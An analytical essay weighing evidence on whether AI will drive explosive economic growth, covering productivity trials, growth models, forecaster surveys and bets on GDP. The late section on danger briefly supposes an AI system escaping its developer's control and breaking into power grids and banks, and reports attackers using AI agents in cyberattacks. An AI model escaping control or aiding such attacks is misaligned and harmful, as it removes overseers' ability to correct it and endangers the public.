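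Firms had to reorganise before they benefited, as they did with electricity. Brynjolfsson and the economists Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then rises above where it started. For example, a company whose 100 employees produce $10 million of services a year might assign ten of them to redesign its work around AI. It would sell only $9 million that year, and its productivity would appear to fall by 10 percent. Two years later, with all 100 back serving customers, it might sell $11.5 million.

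If accountants had counted the redesign as an investment worth $1 million, the company's first-year output would have been $10 million and its productivity wouldn't have fallen. The later figures overstate productivity growth, because part of the rise to $11.5 million is the return on that unrecorded investment.

Hidden investment, like the free services that GDP misses, lowers official growth only while it is increasing. The J-curve could therefore hide a moderate acceleration for a few years, but not growth of 10 percent.

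There is some direct evidence of the dip. *Robotics as an intermediary between AI in code and AI in results*, from the organisers of the Hannover Messe industrial trade fair, cites a fall in productivity of 1.33 percentage points after firms adopt AI. Kristina McElheran, a management professor at the University of Toronto, calls the initial decline "very real". The costs are especially high in robotics, where engineers have to allow for drifting sensors, safety distances, spare parts and hygiene rules. But a company that has wasted its money on AI will also see a dip, so only a later rise in productivity can show that the early spending was an investment.

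The computer's history fits both the J-curve and the bottleneck argument. Productivity growth sped up after a long delay, as the J-curve implies, and slowed again nine years later, as one would expect if computers had sped up only the tasks they could do. The boom was also modest by the standards of this debate, with output per hour growing only 1.8 percentage points faster than it did from 2005 to 2022. If AI follows the same course, people will notice the boom, but the economy won't grow at anything like 10 percent a year.

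### Tests and real work

All these calculations need an estimate of how much time AI saves, and controlled trials give much smaller numbers than AI's test scores would suggest. METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. It covered 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks in software projects where they had worked for five years on average, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly assigned whether programmers could use AI on each task, and found that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The programmers had believed that AI was making them faster, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

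METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning group and 4 percent less for the newcomers, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR also considers the results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20.

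This could hide a large effect. Suppose programmers submit 80 of every 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5 percent of the time on those but half the time on the 20 they keep back. The trial would show a saving of 5 percent, but the true figure would be 14 percent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for this kind of variation in METR's data. The speedup was about 6 percent overall, 12 percent on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25 percent for the programmer who gained most.

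METR thinks that AI probably sped programmers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, and models have improved a lot since. The 19 percent slowdown therefore no longer describes AI's effect on programming well. The trials still show how a system that does well on tests can save little time at work, or even waste it.

Checking is one reason. Suppose a report takes an analyst an hour to write. AI drafts it in two minutes, the analyst spends 20 minutes checking the draft, and one draft in four is so bad that the analyst has to start again. The average report then takes:

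2 + 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 37 minutes

That saves 38 percent of the time. If checking takes 40 minutes, because the mistakes are subtle or the subject is difficult, the saving falls to 5 percent. Even perfect drafts would save at most 63 percent if someone still spent 20 minutes checking each one. Much of the benefit of reliable AI will therefore arrive only when people trust it enough to check less, which may be well after it becomes reliable enough to justify checking less.

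Capable AI may also change the economy slowly because it lacks context that experienced workers have. A test question usually contains everything needed to answer it, but a programmer with five years on a project knows why some of the code looks strange and which customers will complain if it changes. Explaining this to an AI system takes time, and so does fixing the results when nobody explains it. The problem should be smaller in unfamiliar work, where people have less of this knowledge themselves.

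Saving time on one task also may not speed up the whole project. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools* argues that software teams still have to agree on requirements, review code and test it, so producing more code can just leave more of it waiting for review. It cites findings by DORA, a research programme on software teams, that link AI use to faster delivery but less stable software. Korinek and colleagues' savings of 26 to 36 percent per task seem reasonable compared with the trial results, though perhaps a little high for experts working on familiar material.

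### Moll and Imas against double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept nearly everything that technologists say about AI capabilities, including that an explosion in them is already happening and will continue. Yet they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline. They stress that this isn't a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. Like Hanania, they combine fast technical progress with slower economic change, but they apply this view to the future.

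They suggest thinking about income levels before growth rates. For people to be twice as rich in 15 years, incomes must grow by an average of 4.7 percent a year. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it must average 6.1 percent over the next ten. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. The exercise discourages careless claims about growth rates, but it mostly reveals what people already find plausible. China's long boom would have seemed implausible by the same test, although China was catching up with richer countries and could copy their technology.

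Moll and Imas readily admit that economic theory allows explosive growth. An ordinary textbook model produces it once machines can replace workers, because firms can build more machines much faster than a country can raise more people. But they argue that such models rely on several assumptions, all of which would have to hold:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI makes cheap, and don't shift to things that need scarce materials or human workers.
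- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- Cyberattacks that use AI don't destroy a lot of economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The assumption about spending extends Baumol's cost disease. Imas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people value some goods and services partly because a human is involved, and he calls these the relational sector. As AI made other things cheaper, customers would have more money left for these services, where workers can't become a hundred times faster.

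Automation could leave businesses with too few buyers because it moves income from workers to owners, and wealthy owners may spend less of an extra dollar than workers do. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, and the total pay of office and professional workers is 31 percent lower than it would be without AI. Owners could invest the extra money instead, which also creates demand, but they would do so only if they expected customers for what the new factories make.

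The five assumptions are probably not all necessary. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent with almost no help from automated research, but automation has to be very fast. By Korinek and colleagues' measure, AI performed about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026 (14 percent of tasks, a tenth of the time). It would have to perform 30 percent by the start of 2030, a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. Moll and Imas's case is therefore strongest on the speed of automation, where it agrees with the evidence on diffusion, and weaker in its claim that very fast growth also requires AI to transform research.

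### If machines can do nearly everything

The best reply to Moll and Imas is that bottlenecks limit growth only while there is work machines can't do. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, making 95 percent of the economy infinitely productive multiplies output by about 3.6 when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5 percent, but this limit disappears if machines can do that part too.

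Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* explains the mechanism. Once AI can fully replace workers, labour drops out of the equation for output, and only things that people can build more of remain. Jones and Tonetti's figures give an idea of the speeds involved. They assume that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, that its machines and buildings are worth 2.5 years of output, and that 5 percent of them wear out each year. The stock of machines and buildings then grows by:

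0.20 ÷ 2.5 − 0.05 = 3 percent a year

Under these assumptions, full automation would bring double-digit growth only if the machines also improved. If they became 4 percent more productive each year, roughly their past pace across American business, output would grow by about 7 percent at first. If they improved at the computer industry's pace of about 10 percent, output would initially grow by 13 percent. In both cases growth would keep accelerating, because better machines would also build more machines.

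The Foundation for American Innovation objects that explosive growth in these models is highly sensitive to the returns to adding machines. If those returns diminish even slightly, growth eventually settles down, and if they increase slightly, output heads towards infinity. This is a good reason to ignore predictions of infinite output, but a weaker answer to someone who expects ten years of growth at 12 percent, which could happen in either case.

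Timing is the main disagreement. Jones and Tonetti think people will still do some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The blog's main evidence is METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete. METR's tasks take place on a computer, so it is a big step to extend the graph to physical work, as the blog does. Korinek and colleagues leave advances in robotics out of their model and give this as the main reason it stops at 2030.

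Chess and calculus are often easier for machines than walking through a cluttered room, a problem in robotics known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies this to growth and concludes that human labour remains necessary if even one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost. If computing power is limited, the task need only be very costly to automate. The conclusion follows from the assumption, but the assumption is strong, and no one has identified such a task. Rapid growth also doesn't require every task to be automated first. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

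Moll has bet on his side of the argument. He will pay $40,000 to a charity chosen by the philosopher William MacAskill if, by the end of 2033, American GDP per person after inflation rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records these terms, along with larger bets at the same odds between other people. The threshold is higher than the one in Moll and Imas's essay and the deadline is earlier, so growth of 12 percent in 2032 would prove the essay wrong, but Moll would still win the bet. MacAskill doesn't have to think explosive growth is likely, because at four to one his side is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance above 20 percent.

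## What today's figures say about later years

MacAskill and Moll can look at the same economy and bet on opposite sides because growth in one year is only indirect evidence about growth in the next decade. How far a quiet 2026 should change anyone's mind depends on what each view of AI had predicted for it. Most people in this debate hold something close to one of these views:

- Slow diffusion: AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and growth stays near its usual rate well into the 2030s.
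- Delayed jump: little changes until AI can do whole jobs or its own research, and then growth rises abruptly, as the AI Futures Project expects.
- Steady acceleration: AI already adds something to growth and will add more each year. Levanon, in *Economic Outlook*, is close to this view, predicting a sharp upward break in potential GDP, the output an economy can sustain with its workers and equipment in normal use.

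A year without a transformation is evidence that AI is spreading slowly, as a normal technology would, but only to the extent that the other views led people to expect one by then.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise beliefs. It multiplies the prior probability of each view by the chance of a quiet 2026 if that view is right, then divides by the sum of these products so that the results add up to 100 percent. Here "quiet" means growth below 3 percent over the year and unemployment below 5 percent. The actual figures, about 2.2 and 4.0 percent, meet this definition. The probabilities below are invented and assume someone who starts out finding the views equally plausible.

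| View | Before | Chance of a quiet 2026 | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | 33.3% | 95% | 0.317 | 39% |
| Delayed jump | 33.3% | 90% | 0.300 | 37% |
| Steady acceleration | 33.3% | 60% | 0.200 | 24% |

The quiet year is mostly evidence against steady acceleration. It raises the probability of slow diffusion by about five percentage points, but it also raises the probability of a delayed jump, because hardly anyone who holds that view expected the jump by now.

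The result would be very different if believers in a jump had predicted visible effects by 2026. If a quiet year had a 25 percent chance under their view instead of 90 percent, the probability of slow diffusion would rise to 53 percent and that of a delayed jump would fall to 14 percent. Hanania's observation is therefore strong evidence against anyone who forecast upheaval by 2026, but weak evidence against Kokotajlo, who forecast an ordinary economy for that year.

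More quiet years would strengthen the case for slow diffusion, but only gradually. Suppose that, from 2027, each year has a 95 percent chance of being quiet under slow diffusion and a 50 percent chance under steady acceleration, and that under the delayed-jump view the jump has a 20 percent chance of arriving each year. After four more quiet years, at the end of 2030, a person who began with an open mind would give slow diffusion a 66 percent chance, the delayed jump 31 percent and steady acceleration 3 percent.

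The calculation should also include the other half of Hanania's claim, that AI is improving rapidly, because many people who expected slow diffusion also expected slower technical progress. If progress this fast had a 40 percent chance under slow diffusion, 70 percent under the delayed jump and 60 percent under steady acceleration, the two observations together would give these scenarios probabilities of 28, 46 and 26 percent. The delayed jump would then be the most likely, even though the economy has been quiet. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that fast progress shouldn't count against their thesis, since it makes no forecast about capabilities. But that objection isn't available to anyone who believed in slow diffusion partly because they doubted the technology.

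### Scenarios that part after 2027

The chances of a quiet 2026 may be even closer together than the table shows. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all of the difference between Anthropic's modest, substantial and extreme scenarios comes after 2027. If that is right, figures for 2026 should barely change anyone's view of how likely each scenario is.

Korinek and colleagues conclude much the same about jobs. They think the muted effects so far could fit either a modest scenario, in which the effects stay small, or the very beginning of an extreme one. By 2030 the two scenarios would be easy to tell apart. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme one, AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work. Pay in office and professional jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, and pay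 in all other jobs is 34 percent higher.

However, the scenarios diverge late partly because their assumed paths for AI all start from the same place. The model shows that a transformation by 2030 can begin with a year like 2026, but it can't show how likely that is, and Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

They asked 10,980 American adults for their own assumptions, such as when AI will be able to do particular cognitive tasks and how widely people will use it. Using the median answers, the model projects that AI will raise GDP by 8 percent by 2030 and reduce cognitive employment by 4 percent, close to the substantial scenario. Respondents didn't forecast GDP themselves and may not expect faster growth.

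### Why paid debate changed so few minds

If a quiet year changes opinion so little, people's starting probabilities matter a great deal. In Asterisk's August 2026 essay on technologists and economists, this is the explanation for why the two groups still disagree. In Cunningham's collection of forecasts, economists almost uniformly expect AI's effect on growth to be below 3 percent a year, while people in the AI industry expect a much larger effect, in some cases as much as 30 percent.

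The essay's main evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Participants estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert said 25 percent. The institute then had participants share their reasoning and rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers, which should have encouraged them to understand the other side's best arguments. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the experts' was still 25 percent.

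One possible reason was that participants had dozens of other questions to answer. So the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. They spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts did not converge either.

The essay concludes that the arguments are weak. It says this is close to a tautology, since a strong argument is by definition one that changes minds. For example, Jones and Tonetti's model produces growth above 20 percent under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others. A reader who doubts the assumptions behind the faster growth learns little from seeing that they lead to it. According to the essay, people's beliefs about AI and growth come from a lifetime of other evidence, almost none of it about AI.

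The typical expert's probability of explosive growth is 25 percent, or odds of 1 to 3, and the typical superforecaster's final probability is 2.5 percent, or odds of 1 to 39. By Bayes' rule, evidence would have to be 13 times as likely in a world without explosive growth as in a world with it to bring the expert down to the superforecaster's view. In the table above, a quiet 2026 is only about 1.06 times as likely under slow diffusion as under a delayed jump.

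Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two groups largely to bottlenecks, which economists see as serious constraints on growth. The best evidence on this comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. They asked for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress so that they could separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy. The experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it would arrive, the reverse of what Cunningham had argued.

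It also limits what Hanania's first point can settle. If people disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI, they will still disagree about most of the same things after learning that AI has become more capable. Starting beliefs and bottlenecks can both explain the disagreement, though, since a person's view of bottlenecks probably comes from the same lifetime of evidence as their starting beliefs.

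Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within each group than between them, so the two camps look less distinct than in Cunningham's chart. His chart draws on people who had published arguments for their forecasts, whereas Karger and colleagues picked staff at AI companies at random. But only about 3 percent of invited experts completed the survey, and the sample included just 27 people from the AI industry, so it may not represent the industry well either.

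### What forecasters expect of 2030

Pethokoukis reported that about 80 percent of each group in a Forecasting Research Institute survey thought the end of 2030 would look a lot like 2026. Karger and colleagues' survey, which the institute ran on the same four groups, suggests that this doesn't mean the groups expect AI to stall.

Economists gave slow progress by 2030 a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Economists, superforecasters and the public each gave slow and moderate progress a combined chance of between 82 and 87 percent. These figures are average probabilities, not shares of people. Pethokoukis may have had them in mind, but if so, "a lot like 2026" is a poor description, because in the moderate scenario robots wash dishes as quickly as people, driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can, and AI can do nearly all freelance programming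 jobs that would take an experienced person five days.

Respondents did expect economic growth to stay about the same. The median forecast in every group was about 2.5 percent a year up to 2030. Even if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3 percent a year by 2030 and 3.5 percent in the late 2040s. AI experts expected 5.3 percent in the late 2040s, about half the threshold for a transformation.

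The figures for 2026 would therefore not have surprised these forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives the reasons for their forecasts, including the decades that earlier technologies took, an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants. Several economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That is a good reason to start from a low probability, but not to rule out double-digit growth under rapid progress, since such progress would also be unprecedented.

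Bayesian Investor objects that the survey's separation of capability from diffusion makes sense for a few years but not for ten or more. If AI could create companies and mostly run them, growth would no longer have to wait for existing firms to reorganise, though the new companies would still need customers, permits and premises. That ability might make the future unlike electrification, since electric motors could not create or run companies.

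In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to compare AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. On average, they gave a 35 percent chance that it would rank with electricity, 24 percent that it would rank with agriculture, and 11 percent that it would rank with the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, and both groups had raised their estimates since the previous summer.

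Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a normal technology, but agriculture and the rise of humans can't qualify. By that standard, experts saw about a one-in-three chance that AI would be far from normal by 2040. Few of them would see a contradiction in an ordinary 2030 followed by an extraordinary 2040, and an ordinary 2026 is even weaker evidence about 2040.

### The terms of the growth bet

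MacAskill and Moll's bet is one of three, with a combined $60,000 staked on explosive growth and $240,000 against it. In the other two, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. They agreed the terms on the social network X in mid-August 2026.

All three depend on American GDP per person rising, by the end of 2033, to 15 percent above its highest quarterly level up to a year earlier. At 2 percent annual growth, a rise that large takes about seven years.

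Comparing output per person with a peak keeps a recovery from counting as a boom. If output per person fell by 10 percent in a recession and then rose by 15 percent, it would be only 3.5 percent above where it started. Only humans count in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The stakes rise with inflation, and the bet settles as soon as the BEA publishes a qualifying figure.

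The odds imply a 20 percent probability, which falls between the two sides' estimates and is not anyone's forecast. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

Of these views, the bet will test only the delayed jump well. If growth per person rose to 5 percent a year and stayed there for seven years, Americans would be 41 percent richer and most people would say that AI had transformed the economy's prospects, but Moll and Ho would still win the bet. A jump in 2035 would also come too late to count. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a wager that runs until the end of 2044, which suits his view that AI, like electricity, will take decades to work its "ultimate magic". Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects dramatic change but hasn't decided whether it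 will be good or bad.

### Danger without growth

MacAskill has asked for his winnings to go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. People in this debate often link fast growth with danger, but ordinary growth isn't necessarily a sign of safety. AI has to reach millions of workplaces before it can raise GDP much, whereas some of the harms people fear need only one attacker or one system out of control in a laboratory. If growth in 2026 would be equally ordinary whether AI was dangerous or safe, then by Bayes' rule the growth figures are not evidence for either.

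Cyberattacks are the clearest current example. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, often with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. This would hardly show up in GDP. If an attack cost American companies $10 billion, the loss would equal 0.03 percent of a year's output, and the security software they bought afterwards would count towards GDP as investment.

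The centre also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This is the main reason for calm, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience over restriction.

However, defences also take time to spread. An attacker can adopt a new tool in an afternoon, while a hospital may need months to replace an old system, so the obstacles that delay AI's benefits can also delay protection from it. Even if defences keep stopping the same share of attacks, more will succeed as attempts increase. At a 95 percent success rate for defenders, 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, as do 200 of 4,000.

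Loss of control is harder to judge, because there is no similar record of attempts and failures. The self-improvement loop would run inside AI companies first, so a company might lose control of a system before customers had anything like it. Slow diffusion would still reduce the danger somewhat by delaying the use of such a system in power grids and banks, but it would offer little protection if the system could break into them.

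Some forecasters expect a fairly ordinary economy but also see great danger. One economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected growth of 3.5 percent a year up to 2030 and at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe by 2050. A superforecaster who expected 3.84 percent growth put the chance of human extinction at 40 percent if anyone developed artificial general intelligence, and thought someone probably would by 2050. Both came from the quarter of respondents with the highest growth forecasts, so they aren't typical. Korinek and colleagues leave catastrophic risks out of their model, so even their modest scenario is not a forecast that AI will be safe.

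### Signs to watch

GDP is one of the slowest ways to find out which view is right. The thresholds below are judgements, but they show where the views differ.

| What to measure | Slow diffusion | Delayed jump | Steady acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2–3% a year into the 2030s | 2–3%, then above 10% within a few years | 3–5% for several years |
| Total factor productivity growth | Near its recent 0.7% a year | The same until the jump | Rises towards 2% a year |
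| AI's share of all work | Rises slowly even as AI improves | Low, then rises very fast | Rises clearly every year |
| Speed of AI research | The speedup levels off, or matters little outside | The speedup keeps growing | A moderate, lasting speedup |
| Jobs made up of a few routine tasks | Shrink slowly | Collapse one after another, for workers of all ages | Shrink steadily, with pay falling behind |

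The last two rows are the most useful for distinguishing slow diffusion from a delayed jump, because they could change before growth does. If Anthropic's research kept speeding up through 2027 and employers stopped needing experienced workers in the simplest exposed jobs, the case for a jump would be much stronger, even with growth at 2 percent. If the speedup faded and those workers kept their jobs while AI handled nearly all their tasks, the case would weaken. Outsiders can track the jobs in payroll data, but they depend on what AI companies disclose to track the research.

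Rising interest rates might also be an early sign of fast growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise before the growth arrives. Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026) reports that professional forecasters predict productivity growth of 1.8 percent and real rates of 1.7 percent, only modestly higher than before. A rise in rates would not be clear evidence of coming growth, since government borrowing or data centre construction could also cause it.

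Steady acceleration is the hardest view to confirm, because the difference between 2 and 3 percent growth is about the size of a revision to one quarter's figures. Econbrowser notes that breaks in productivity are hard to see as they happen, and that people talked of a "new economy" in the 1990s years before the data supported it. Anthropic's scenarios diverge only after 2027, so 2028 is the first full year of growth that could help much in telling them apart, and the BEA won't publish its first estimate for that year until early 2029.
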